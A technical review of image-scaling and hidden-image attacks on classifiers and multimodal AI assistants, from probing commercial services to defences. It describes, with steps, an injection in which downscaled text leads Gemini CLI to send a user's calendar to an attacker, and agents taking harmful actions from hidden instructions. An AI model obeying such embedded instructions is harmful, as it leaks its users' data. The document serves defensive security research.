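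A simple blur should weaken a picture hidden for nearest-neighbour scaling more than it weakens one hidden for bilinear scaling, contrary to what Xiao and colleagues expected of filtering. A filter that averages 3 by 3 pixels mixes each altered pixel with eight clean neighbours, which leaves a picture hidden for nearest-neighbour scaling at one ninth of its strength. An attack on bilinear scaling at a ratio of 8 alters 2-by-2 patches, so the same filter leaves the hidden picture at four ninths of its strength. A classifier may miss even this stronger picture, and in the test on raw camera data mentioned earlier, an averaging filter reduced the attack's success to 0.

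An attacker who knows the filter can include it when calculating the attack image. Blurring over 3 by 3 pixels and then applying nearest-neighbour scaling is equivalent to scaling with a flat kernel three pixels wide. By the cost formula, the source image must then be three times as large on each side to hide the picture equally well. Including the filter from the start works better than applying the inverse of the blur to the finished attack image, which would often require pixel values outside 0 to 255.

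Converting an image to greyscale does little harm to an image-scaling attack, although Xiao and colleagues group it with filtering. Greyscale conversion combines the three colour values within each pixel, while scaling combines values from different pixels within each colour channel, so the order of the two operations makes no difference apart from rounding. The model therefore still receives the hidden picture, but in grey.

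Mirroring leaves the attack intact if the scaler samples symmetrically, as OpenCV's bilinear function does. The older TensorFlow version that Quiring and colleagues examined read pixels 0, 8, 16 and so on at a ratio of 8. After mirroring, those positions hold the original pixels 1,791, 1,783, 1,775 and so on. The attacker altered none of these, so the hidden picture no longer appears in the scaled image.

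Rotation by a small angle is much more destructive. Turning a 1,792-pixel image by one degree moves the pixels at the middle of each edge by almost 16 pixels, about twice the distance between sampling points. Rotation also requires interpolation, which blends altered pixels with clean ones. Even an attacker who knows the angle would have to model that interpolation, and turning the attack image the other way would blend its pixels again.

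### Pictures hidden by transparency

Some attacks use a preprocessing step that has nothing to do with resolution. A PNG file can store a transparency value for each pixel, called alpha, alongside red, green and blue. An image viewer blends the pixel with the background, so a pixel of value C with opacity α on a background of value B appears as

V = αC + (1 − α)B

Many vision pipelines discard each pixel's alpha (transparency) value and pass only its three colour values to the model. In 2025, Qi Xia and Qian Chen of the University of Texas at San Antonio described AlphaDog, an attack on such pipelines. The attacker stores the picture meant for the model in the colour channels and chooses alpha values that make people see a different picture.

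On a white background, the attacker needs α = (255 − V)/(255 − C), where V is the grey level people see and C is the one the model receives. If people are to see a light grey of 200 while the model receives a dark grey of 60, α must be 55/195, or about 0.28. The visible picture cannot be darker than the hidden one at any pixel, so the attacker darkens the hidden picture and brightens the visible one beforehand. Because each pixel has one alpha value for all three colours, the method is exact only for grey pictures.

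The attack works at any image size and needs no knowledge of the scaling function, and neither area scaling nor a median filter would stop it. However, the attack depends on the viewer's background. On a black background, the pixel in the example would have a value of 17, and the visible picture would look dark or turn into something else. A pipeline can prevent the attack by blending every image with a fixed background before it discards alpha. If that background is white, the model receives the same picture that a person sees in a viewer with a white background. An operator can also detect many such files by blending them with both black and white and comparing the results.

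## Black-box tests of commercial image services and browsers

An outside attacker sees only a commercial image service's answers to uploaded pictures, and has to work out from them which function shrinks the pictures and to what size. Developers mostly choose from a short list of functions and sizes, so a few hundred queries are often enough.

### Probe images that hold four pictures

Most of the networks that Xiao and colleagues looked at in 2019 took square inputs of 201 to 300 pixels a side, and the usual default methods were nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic scaling. The researchers searched all 100 sizes with these three methods in two libraries, OpenCV and Pillow:

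100 sizes × 2 libraries × 3 methods = 600 combinations

An attacker could hide a picture for one combination at a time and wait until the service names it. To save queries, Xiao and colleagues put four pictures (a zebra, a dog, a rat and a cat) into each probe image:

1. Assign a different combination of size, library and method to each animal.
2. Place each animal in its own quarter of a blank white image and shrink the result with the assigned combination.
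3. For each shrunken picture, compute an attack image that uses the blank white image as its source.
4. Merge the four attack images into one file and send it to the service.

If the service returns "dog", it probably uses the combination assigned to the dog. With four combinations in each probe, searching all 600 takes 150 queries and a few minutes. More animals per probe would reduce the number of queries, but each animal would be smaller and harder to recognise. One example probe, 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, covers OpenCV's bilinear function at output sizes of 201, 202, 203 and 204 pixels.

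A probe doesn't have to fool a person, so the attacker can ignore how it looks at full size. But 200 of the combinations use Pillow's bilinear or bicubic function, which have wide kernels. A picture made for these kernels is visible in the full-size file, so a service that uses a different function might recognise it too and give a false match. The method also finds nothing if the service uses area scaling, which leaves only a faint trace of a picture hidden for a narrow kernel. The attacker couldn't tell whether the service used area scaling or had an input size outside the search range.

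### Four services in 2019

Xiao and colleagues used their probes on image recognition services from Microsoft, Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent. The last column gives each service's answer to an example image with a hidden wolf.

| Service | Inferred size | Inferred function | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | 227 × 227 | OpenCV bilinear | Wolf, 98% |
| Baidu | 256 × 256 | OpenCV bicubic | Grey wolf, 94% |
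| Aliyun | 224 × 224 | OpenCV bilinear | Grey wolf, 49%; white wolf, 30% |
| Tencent | 224 × 224 | OpenCV bilinear | Grey wolf, 88% |

The inferred sizes are plausible. VGG19 and several other networks take inputs of 224 pixels a side, AlexNet takes 227, and the ResNet-50 pipeline described earlier shrinks images to 256 before cropping them. A faulty method would be unlikely to produce such commonly used sizes from 100 candidates.

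For a larger test, the researchers collected 935 pictures from 17 categories, none of them sheep or similar animals, and cropped them to 800 by 600 pixels. They hid the same picture of a sheep in every one. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent ranked "sheep" or "goat" first for all 935. Azure returned a description and a list of tags, and for more than 60% of the images the tags included "sheep" with a confidence above 0.9.

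The hidden sheep was always the same, so each service's model should have received nearly the same picture 935 times. The test therefore confirms that the visible picture makes no difference to the model, but it gives little evidence of how well other hidden pictures would work. With exactly the right settings, Azure should have returned almost the same confidence every time. Its confidence varied, which suggests that its pipeline contained an extra step or that the model behind the tags used a different input size.

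Many of the 935 images probably no longer looked normal, but the researchers didn't ask anyone to check. Shrinking an 800-by-600-pixel image to 224 by 224 gives ratios of only 3.6 and 2.7. In the 2020 study by Quiring and colleagues, people mostly missed hidden pictures only at ratios above 5. For an average difference of 100 brightness levels, the earlier formula gives a PSNR between 12 and 18 dB, depending on where the bilinear kernel falls. An attacker could avoid this problem by using a larger source image, if the service accepts one.

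### What the companies said

Xiao and colleagues reported the problem to all four companies before publication. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent confirmed it and said they were working on a fix. Microsoft acknowledged it and was discussing possible solutions. None of the four seems to have announced a fix since.

In 2021, *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* reported that adversarial examples on Tencent's image analysis service still worked better when they exploited the scaling step. This suggests that Tencent may not have fixed the problem Xiao and colleagues found, though they may have tested a different Tencent service.

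The 2019 results show how four services behaved in mid-2019 or earlier. Any of the companies could have changed its scaling function or model afterwards without telling customers. The four services were not a random sample, so the results don't show how common the weakness was among image services. All four label what is in a picture. Xiao and colleagues named content filters from Google, Amazon and Microsoft as possible targets but did not test them.

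### Browsers that shrink pictures for people

Browsers also shrink pictures, but a person sees the result. This reverses the usual attack, since an automated check might analyse the full-size file while a visitor sees the hidden picture.

Xiao and colleagues tested a 672-by-224-pixel image that showed a sheep at its original size. They put it on a web page, used the page's code to display it at 224 by 224 pixels in Firefox, Edge, Internet Explorer, Chrome and Safari, and reported that the deception could work in browsers too. They had designed the image for OpenCV's bilinear function and had not adapted it to any browser.

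The choice of size probably helped, because at a ratio of 3 OpenCV's bilinear and bicubic functions both read only the middle column of every three. A browser that placed its kernels the same way would have shown the wolf with either method. On a high-density screen, however, a browser may use 448 physical pixels to draw an image 224 units wide, which lowers the ratio to 1.5. The browser would then also read unaltered columns.

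The researchers suggested two uses for such files. An advertiser of illegal drugs could post a picture that looks harmless at full size but shows the drugs in a phone's browser. A fraudster could send a scanned contract that displays different terms on two people's screens. They did not demonstrate either use, and readable contract text would require much finer control than a picture of a wolf. They also noted that a web page can already show different pictures to different browsers with a few lines of JavaScript. The attack would mainly help someone who can upload a picture but cannot add code to the page.

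Chrome 63 dates from 2017, Firefox 59 from 2018, and Safari 8 from 2014, so the test doesn't show how current browsers behave.

### Finding the settings from labels alone

The probe images work only if the service recognises a hidden animal. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, developed a method that needs no hidden picture and can also identify cropping and JPEG compression. The attacker sees only the label that the service returns and proceeds as follows:

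1. Take two pictures with different labels and repeatedly reduce the differences between them, until they differ by one brightness level in one pixel but still get different labels. This takes about 40 queries.
2. Guess a setting, such as bilinear scaling to 224 by 224 pixels.
3. Change many pixels in both pictures, keeping only changes that would leave the scaled result exactly the same if the guess were right. The attacker can do this offline, without any queries.
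4. Send both changed pictures to the service. If either label changes, the guess is wrong.

The two pictures are so close to the point where the label changes that almost any difference in the model's input is likely to give them both the same label. If the guess is right, the model receives the same input as before, so neither label changes. A wrong guess can also leave both labels unchanged by chance, so the attacker repeats the last two steps. If each trial has a 50% chance of exposing a wrong guess, for example, seven trials reduce the chance of missing it to below 1%.

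Sitawarin and colleagues tried this on classifiers that Hugging Face hosts online, choosing ten at random for each experiment. Most of the hosted models have public preprocessing settings, so they could check their answers, which Xiao and colleagues could not do with the commercial services.

| Unknown step | Settings considered | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Resizing | Any size from 200 to 800 pixels | 632 |
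| Resizing | Seven typical sizes, bilinear or bicubic | 49 |
| Central crop | Any size | 52 |
| JPEG compression | Quality 50 to 100 | 70 |

The number of queries for an arbitrary size varied widely, with a standard deviation of 543, because the attacker must try the sizes one by one. Cropping is much easier to identify. If the guessed crop is larger than the real one, the labels don't change, so the attacker can use each answer to decide whether to try a smaller or a larger crop. When a service combines several steps, the attacker can identify them one after another.

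The method assumes that the same picture always gets the same label. A service that adds random noise before classification would break this assumption near the point where labels change. Sitawarin and colleagues cite earlier work in which a little random noise hindered all the label-only attacks of the time.

### What the settings are worth to an attacker

Label-only attacks such as HopSkipJump, described earlier, waste many queries if they don't account for preprocessing. When nearest-neighbour scaling shrinks a picture from 1,024 to 224 pixels a side, it reads only 4.8% of the pixels. Random noise added to the other 95% never reaches the model, so two different queries can produce the same model input.

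An attacker who knows the settings can avoid this waste by shrinking the picture to the model's input size and attacking the smaller version, which the service doesn't need to resize. Once the attack succeeds, the attacker calculates the smallest change to the full-size picture that produces the same result after scaling.

Sitawarin and colleagues measured the benefit on a ResNet-18 classifier they ran themselves, not on the hosted models or a commercial service. They used 1,000 pictures, with 5,000 queries for each. The table shows their results for HopSkipJump when any wrong label counted as a success. The last column converts the whole-picture norm into a typical change per colour value.

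| Preprocessing | Attacker knows it? | Norm | Typical change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.6 | 2.4 levels |
| Nearest-neighbour | No | 16.5 | 2.4 levels |
| Nearest-neighbour | Yes | 3.7 | 0.5 levels |
| Bilinear | No | 25.5 | 3.7 levels |
| Bilinear | Yes | 6.0 | 0.9 levels |
| Bicubic | No | 20.6 | 3.0 levels |
| Bicubic | Yes | 4.5 | 0.6 levels |

Sitawarin and colleagues conclude that a single preprocessing step can make an ordinary attack up to seven times less effective. Much of this factor is due to picture size. A picture 1,024 pixels on a side has about 21 times as many pixels as one 224 pixels on a side, so the same change per pixel gives a perturbation norm 4.6 times as large. Measured per pixel, an attack that is unaware of nearest-neighbour scaling does no worse than an attack on the classifier alone, and an attacker who knows the scaling settings needs less than a quarter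 as much change. Gao and colleagues, who divided their norms by the scaling ratio to account for picture size, report results that agree with this.

An attacker who doesn't know the preprocessing settings can't make up for it with more queries. In a test with nearest-neighbour scaling and up to 50,000 queries per picture, progress slowed after about 10,000, and the attack that didn't account for the settings never matched the one that did. An attacker who plans to use thousands of queries therefore benefits from first using 49 or even 632 to find the settings.

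Knowing the settings also helps with JPEG compression, which an attacker can't avoid by choosing a suitable picture size. At quality 60, a version of the attack that accounts for compression reduced the norm from 9.2 to 1.5. This is less than the 3.6 needed without compression, perhaps because rounding can enlarge a small change, as in the earlier example.

### Has anyone used the attack maliciously?

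There appears to be no documented case of a malicious image-scaling attack on an image service. Xiao and colleagues said in 2019 that they had no evidence of anyone using the method to poison training data. In 2025, security researchers at Trail of Bits demonstrated scaling attacks on Google Assistant and other AI products. Barracuda's *Picture imperfect* (2026) describes criminals who used a modified picture to deliver the XWorm trojan, but they did not use scaling. Barracuda mentions downscaling only as something attackers can exploit.

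A lack of skill or tools is unlikely to be the reason, because the code from the 2019 paper is public, as Bentham's Gaze points out. Attackers may have had easier options. *Cloud-based Image Classification Service Is Not Robust To Simple Transformations* (Goodman and Wei, 2019) found that adding noise, rotating the image or removing its colour could mislead commercial classifiers. None of these requires knowledge of the scaling function.

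Some attacks may also have gone unnoticed. A picture that gets past a content filter this way is treated like any other permitted picture, so an operator who doesn't compare the scaled-down copy with the full-size file has no reason to investigate. Lohn suggested that dissidents could also use the method to get political images past automated censorship, and they would have good reason not to publicise it.

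## Tests of multimodal assistants and agents

An image-scaling attack that hides an instruction from the user of an AI assistant may cause the assistant to send an email the user never meant to send. Trail of Bits noted in 2025 that newer models rarely require a fixed input size, but that the software around them may still shrink large images.

These attacks involve more steps than an attack on a classifier. The model must read the hidden text and treat it as an instruction, and the assistant must have a tool that can carry out the instruction without anyone intervening. A test of whether a model can read hidden text therefore doesn't show whether the whole attack would work.

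### How current assistants resize images

Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* gives the exact resizing rule. The service picks the largest size that keeps the image's proportions and satisfies both the edge limit and the patch limit. For most pictures, the patch limit determines the size. A scanned A4 page of 1,075 by 1,520 pixels is within the standard edge limit of 1,568 pixels, but it needs 2,145 patches and the patch limit is 1,568, so the service shrinks it to 924 by 1,307 pixels.

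The table applies the rules of Anthropic and OpenAI to the earlier example of a 4,000-by-3,000-pixel photograph.

| Model and setting | Size after resizing | Scaling ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.7 and later | 2,212 × 1,659 | 1.8 |
| Other Claude models | 1,269 × 952 | 3.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra, default | 4,000 × 3,000 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | About 1,824 × 1,368 | 2.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 512 × 384 | 7.8 |
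| GPT-4o, high | 1,024 × 768 | 3.9 |

Most of these ratios are too low to hide a picture well. In the 2020 visibility study, people mostly missed hidden pictures only at ratios above 5. An attacker can raise the ratio by using a larger source image, but Anthropic limits images to 8,000 pixels a side and 10 MB. A square image with sides of 8,000 pixels would shrink by a ratio of 7.3 on the standard models and 4.1 on the newer ones. A detailed photograph of that size, 64 million pixels, would normally exceed 10 MB as a PNG, so the attacker would need a simple picture that compresses well, or a JPEG, which damages the hidden text.

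GPT-6 Astra's low setting gives an attacker more room, because a source image 8,192 pixels on each side would shrink by a ratio of 16. The developer's choice of setting can also determine whether the service shrinks an image at all. In an example from OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator*, the service rejects a 6,000-by-6,000-pixel image sent to GPT-5.6 at the "original" setting but shrinks it by a ratio of 3.75 at the "high" setting.

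Google states its limits in tokens, the units in which a model processes its input. *Media resolution* lists 280 tokens per image at the low setting for Gemini 3 and 4, 1,120 by default and 2,240 at the highest setting, which Google recommends for agents that operate a computer. Token counts don't reveal pixel dimensions, so an attacker would have to find those by testing. For the older Gemini 2.0, *Calculating multimodal input tokens* says that the service crops and scales larger images into tiles of 768 by 768 pixels. The example photograph takes 24 tiles by that document's formula, so it would need little shrinking.

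An attacker needs to know both the scaling ratio and the kernel width. Anthropic's and OpenAI's documentation gives the ratio but not the width, because it doesn't name the resizing functions that their services use.

### The Trail of Bits demonstrations

In August 2025, Trail of Bits reported successful attacks on six products: Gemini CLI (Google's command-line tool), Gemini's website, the Gemini API (through a separate program called llm), Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and the AI agent Genspark. It did not report how many images it tried, how often the attack worked, or whether it failed on other products, so the attack's reliability is unclear. Trail of Bits calls the weakness widespread, though five of the six products involve Google's services. News reports such as SecurityWeek's *AI Systems Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Image Scaling Attack* repeat Trail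 of Bits' account and add no independent test.

Before attacking a product, Trail of Bits had to work out how the product shrank images. The firm used geometric patterns, including checkerboards, concentric circles, bands and slanted edges, because each resizing function distorts them differently. The 2019 probe images had relied on a classifier recognising hidden animals.

A calculation with two striped patterns illustrates the principle. In both, the stripes alternate between brightness 50 and 200, the scaling ratio is 8, and the kernels fall midway between pixels. The narrow stripes are one pixel wide, and the wide ones are two pixels wide, with a light stripe under the centre of every kernel.

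| Scaling method | Narrow stripes become | Wide stripes become |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 50 or 200 | 200 |
| Bilinear, fixed width | 125 | 200 |
| Bicubic, fixed width | 125 | 219 |
| Area | 125 | 125 |

Each method gives a different pair of results. The value of 219 is brighter than anything in the source because a bicubic kernel gives the outer pixels negative weights. The same effect produces bright or dark fringes, called ringing, near the edges of larger shapes. An assistant that only describes a picture would probably not distinguish 200 from 219, but it might mention fringes or false stripes. Trail of Bits found that its patterns were usually enough to identify both the algorithm and the library's implementation of it.

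The most serious demonstration stole calendar data through Gemini CLI. It used Zapier, a service that connects applications such as calendars and email, through a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of giving models access to outside tools. The attack worked as follows:

1. The user uploads an image that looks harmless and sees no preview.
2. The scaled image contains readable text, which the model treats as an instruction.
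3. The model calls Zapier, which collects data from the user's Google Calendar and emails it to the attacker.

Gemini CLI didn't require the user to approve the last step because its settings file contained "trust=True", which allows every action by the connected server. Trail of Bits says this was the default configuration for Zapier's server.

Google didn't regard this as a vulnerability. According to AllMind AI's *Honey, I shrunk the image and now I'm pwned*, a short summary of news coverage, Google acknowledged the findings but said the attack required users to override the default safety settings. Both accounts can be true if Gemini CLI asks for confirmation by default and Zapier's configuration turns this off. A user who copied that configuration might not realise it removed a safeguard. Google also addressed only the final action, but the hidden text still reached the model in products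 where the attack didn't depend on the Zapier setting.

A month earlier, after the security company Tracebit found an unrelated flaw in Gemini CLI, Google had told SC Media that the tool's security relied on sandboxing, which isolates commands from the rest of the computer. Tracebit noted that sandboxing was off by default. Even with sandboxing on, a trusted outside service could probably still send the email. Google doesn't seem to have announced any change to its image scaling since the Trail of Bits report.

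### How Anamorpher hides text

Trail of Bits also released Anamorpher, an open-source tool that creates attack images for nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic scaling and displays the scaled results. For bicubic scaling, the attacker chooses a picture with large dark areas. The tool brightens the pixels that the kernel weights most heavily, so the background turns red after scaling while the letters stay black. It calculates the changes by least squares, much as the 2019 attack did.

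Hiding text takes less change than hiding a photograph, because the letters only need enough contrast to be readable. If the background has to rise by 128 levels in only the red channel, the earlier formula gives a PSNR of about 25 dB at a ratio of 8 with a fixed-width bicubic kernel, and 19 dB at a ratio of 4. For a photograph that differs by 100 levels in all three channels, the PSNR at a ratio of 8 is 22 dB. However, red specks on a dark background may be more noticeable than these figures suggest, and Trail of Bits did not report testing this with viewers.

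### Adjusting an image from the model's answers

The *Chameleon* program by Zeeshan and Satti, described earlier, adjusts the noise in a picture for up to 50 rounds, based on Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers. One version keeps a change only if the score improves. The other uses a genetic algorithm that combines candidates from a population of 20.

The abstract reports a success rate of 84.5%, compared with 32.1% for fixed attacks. Neither figure appears in the detailed results, which list 87 successes in 100 trials for the simple search and 91 for the genetic algorithm. Those results don't include a fixed attack for comparison. The abstract also reports that the accuracy of multi-step decisions fell by more than 45%, but the paper gives no separate results for this.

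All the trials used one model and only 20 images. The success rates are identical to the rates at which the model gave an unintended classification or response, so a trial apparently counted as a success if the answer changed, even if the model followed no hidden instruction. One of the five questions asked the model to look for anomalies or modifications, and noise in the image could change the answer to that question even without hidden content. Zeeshan and Satti don't report how often answers changed for clean images or for images with plain random noise.

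They call the changes imperceptible based on a pixel distance, but did not test them on human viewers. The average distance was 0.085 for the simple search and 0.069 for the genetic algorithm, on a scale where 1 is the full brightness range. These distances correspond to typical changes of 22 and 18 brightness levels, or PSNR values of about 21 and 23 dB. The largest distance, 0.22, corresponds to 13 dB, low enough that Quiring and colleagues would have counted the attack as failed.

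The experiment also seems to bypass Google's own resizing. Zeeshan and Satti compared three scaling methods, which they could do only by shrinking the images themselves before sending them. Success rates ranged from 86% to 92%, but an attack that depended on a particular kernel should have worked much better with that kernel than with the others. *Chameleon* may show that Gemini 2.5 Flash was sensitive to noise, but it is weak evidence about scaling.

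### Text hidden in textured scenes

Zhao and colleagues tested hidden text on a wider range of models in 2026. They used an image generator that takes a scene description, such as woven fabric or dense foliage, and a black-and-white map of the text. The generator arranges the light and dark parts of the scene to follow the letters. The researchers ran an open model, Qwen2.5-VL, on each picture at 512 by 512 pixels and again after Lanczos scaling to 64 by 64. They kept the pictures whose text the model could read only at the smaller size, and used them to train the generator further.

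For the final test, they combined 30 instructions with 10 scenes and fixed the resulting 300 images before showing any to a commercial model. They asked each model to describe the image and report any text. Gemini 3 Pro compared each answer with the hidden instruction, without seeing the image. An attack counted as successful if the model missed the instruction at full size and recovered it from the smaller copy. The table also shows results for QR-Monster, an existing generator that can hide patterns in scenes.

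| Model | QR-Monster, 64 pixels | New method, 64 pixels | New method, 128 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.3% | 60.3% | 15.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.3% | 57.7% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 47.7% | 62.7% | 17.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32.0% | 54.3% | 7.0% |

At 224 and 336 pixels, no model exceeded 10.7%. Asking directly about text probably raised these rates, since a model is less likely to look for writing when the user asks about something else. But the researchers asked the same question about the full-size images, and the models mostly failed to find the text there. The researchers don't claim that people would miss it too.

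Zhao and colleagues themselves shrank the images and describe 64 pixels as a stress test rather than a typical input size. No setting in the earlier table shrinks a photograph nearly that far. GPT-6 Astra's low setting can shrink an image by the same factor of 8, from 4,096 pixels to 512, but the attack would then need text that the model can read at 512 pixels and not at 4,096. Enlarging one of the existing images wouldn't help, because the service would shrink it back to the 512-pixel version that the models usually failed to read.

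The success rate also depends on how much of the text a model has to recover. In a separate test of defences, the attack succeeded 61.4% of the time when partial recovery counted, but only 15.7% when an exact match was required. The lower figure may understate the danger, since a model could follow an instruction without reproducing every word.

### From reading an instruction to following it

Zhao and colleagues also tested the images on two agents that used a web page containing ordinary controls, controls planted by the attacker and one image. The table compares their images with a baseline.

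| Agent and result | Baseline | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash: reported the hidden text | 37.3% | 67.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash: took a relevant harmful action | 2.3% | 4.0% |
| GPT-4o: reported the hidden text | 12.7% | 30.3% |
| GPT-4o: took a relevant harmful action | 1.7% | 3.7% |

With 300 cases per agent, Gemini took harmful actions in 12 cases with the new images and 7 with the baseline, while GPT-4o did so in 11 and 5. Neither difference is large enough to rule out chance. It is much clearer that the agents usually did not act on the hidden text they reported. Gemini took a harmful action in about 6% of the cases in which it reported the text, and GPT-4o in about 12%.

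These low rates are consistent with the Trail of Bits demonstrations, which only had to show that an attack could work. A 4% success rate may also be enough for an attacker who can send many images. But assuming that an agent is compromised whenever it can read a hidden instruction would greatly overestimate the danger in this test.

The newest models in published tests of image-scaling attacks appear to be Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.5-Plus. A short search found no such tests of Claude 5, GPT-6 or Gemini 4. Newer models may read faint text better, which would help an attacker, but they may also be better at ignoring instructions in images. Higher limits on image resolution make the attack harder because they reduce the scaling ratio.

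### Aliasing and coarse structure

Anamorpher and the textured scenes hide text in different ways, and the same defence doesn't work against both. Anamorpher relies on aliasing, so antialiasing weakens its attacks. In the example with a red background, a fixed-width bicubic kernel raises the background by 128 levels, while area scaling at the same ratio of 8 raises it by only about 6, which would make the letters very hard to read.

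In the textured scenes, the letters consist of broad light and dark regions. Averaging removes the distracting leaves or threads but preserves these regions.

| Study | How the image carries the attack | Likely effect of antialiasing |
|---|---|---|
| Trail of Bits | A few heavily weighted pixels (aliasing) | Strongly weakens it |
| Zeeshan and Satti | Optimised noise, with no demonstrated hidden text | Unclear |
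| Zhao and colleagues | Coarse light and dark regions | Little or none |

Shrinking an attack image with area scaling can distinguish the two mechanisms. Text that depends on aliasing should fade, while text in the coarse structure should remain. Changing the output size by a few per cent also breaks up aliased text but has little effect on broad letters.

This difference also affects detection. ScaleGuard, the detector by Zhao and colleagues, compares a 512-pixel view with nine smaller versions, made at 256, 128 and 64 pixels with area, bicubic and Lanczos scaling. It rejects an image if text that is absent from the large view appears consistently in the small ones. This suits text in coarse structure, but aliased text made for an output of 1,456 by 819 pixels might appear in none of the nine versions. A service would therefore also have to check the exact version that its model receives.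 ScaleGuard rejected no clean images, but its two tests included only 110 of them, so the true false-positive rate could still be nearly 3%.

Some attacks hide text in images without relying on scaling. *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (2025) describes one that writes instructions into a picture through small pixel changes. In July 2026, Sood reported in *Researchers hid a prompt injection inside a PNG* that a harmless-looking image could lead AI coding assistants to expose sensitive data. A service that removes every weakness in its scaling step therefore still has to deal with instructions in images.

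### Rejecting large images and showing the model's view

Trail of Bits recommends limiting the dimensions of uploaded images instead of shrinking them. This prevents attacks that depend on the service's resizing, however the text is hidden. It is inconvenient, though, because an ordinary 12-megapixel photograph exceeds the limits of every Claude model.

Anthropic already lets developers have individual images rejected if they are too large, using a setting called "oversized_image", but the default is to shrink them. It offers the setting to keep pixel coordinates accurate, not as a security measure. The setting doesn't cover PDF pages, which the service converts to images at a size the developer can't control.

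Anthropic always rejects oversized screenshots from its computer-use tools and tells developers to resize them first, which moves the scaling step into the developer's own program. Pillow antialiases resized images by default, but OpenCV doesn't, so a developer could follow the instructions and still reintroduce the weakness to image-scaling attacks.

If images must be shrunk, Trail of Bits recommends showing users the image that the model receives, even in command-line tools. A preview would expose both aliased text and text in coarse structure, provided the user could recognise it. The program would have to display the scaled image at its actual size, since a viewer that resized it again could hide the text. A preview is little use when an agent collects images from web pages unsupervised. None of these studies measured how often users would notice an instruction in a preview.

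### Limiting what hidden text can do

Asking for confirmation before a sensitive action would have interrupted the calendar attack at its last stage. Confirmation helps no matter how the attacker hid the instruction, but only if the user understands the request. A prompt that names the recipient and the data gives the user a chance to notice something odd, whereas a general request to "use Zapier" might not. Users who see many prompts may also approve them without reading. Trail of Bits later bypassed human-approval protections in three agent platforms, so developers have to secure the confirmation step as well.

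Asking users to confirm tool calls also doesn't protect the assistant's answers. If hidden text makes an assistant misreport the total on an invoice, no tool runs, so no confirmation prompt appears, and the user may pay the wrong amount.

Trail of Bits considers secure system design the strongest defence. Digitpatrox's *New AI attack hides data-theft prompts in downscaled images* connects this advice to a June 2025 paper on design patterns that resist prompt injection. The general idea is to assume that a model will sometimes obey hidden text, and to limit the damage in advance. For example, an assistant that processes invoices could use one model, with no access to tools, to read each image and return only a date, an amount and an account number. A separate program would check these values and prepare the payment without receiving any other text from the image.

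An attacker could still falsify one of the values, but couldn't make the assistant search a calendar or send an email. This restriction makes the system less flexible, since it also can't respond to an unexpected but legitimate request in a document. A general assistant can use a weaker version of the restriction, with access only to the tools each task needs. For example, it wouldn't have access to email when asked to describe a photograph. Neither Trail of Bits nor Zhao and colleagues tested such designs against hidden text.
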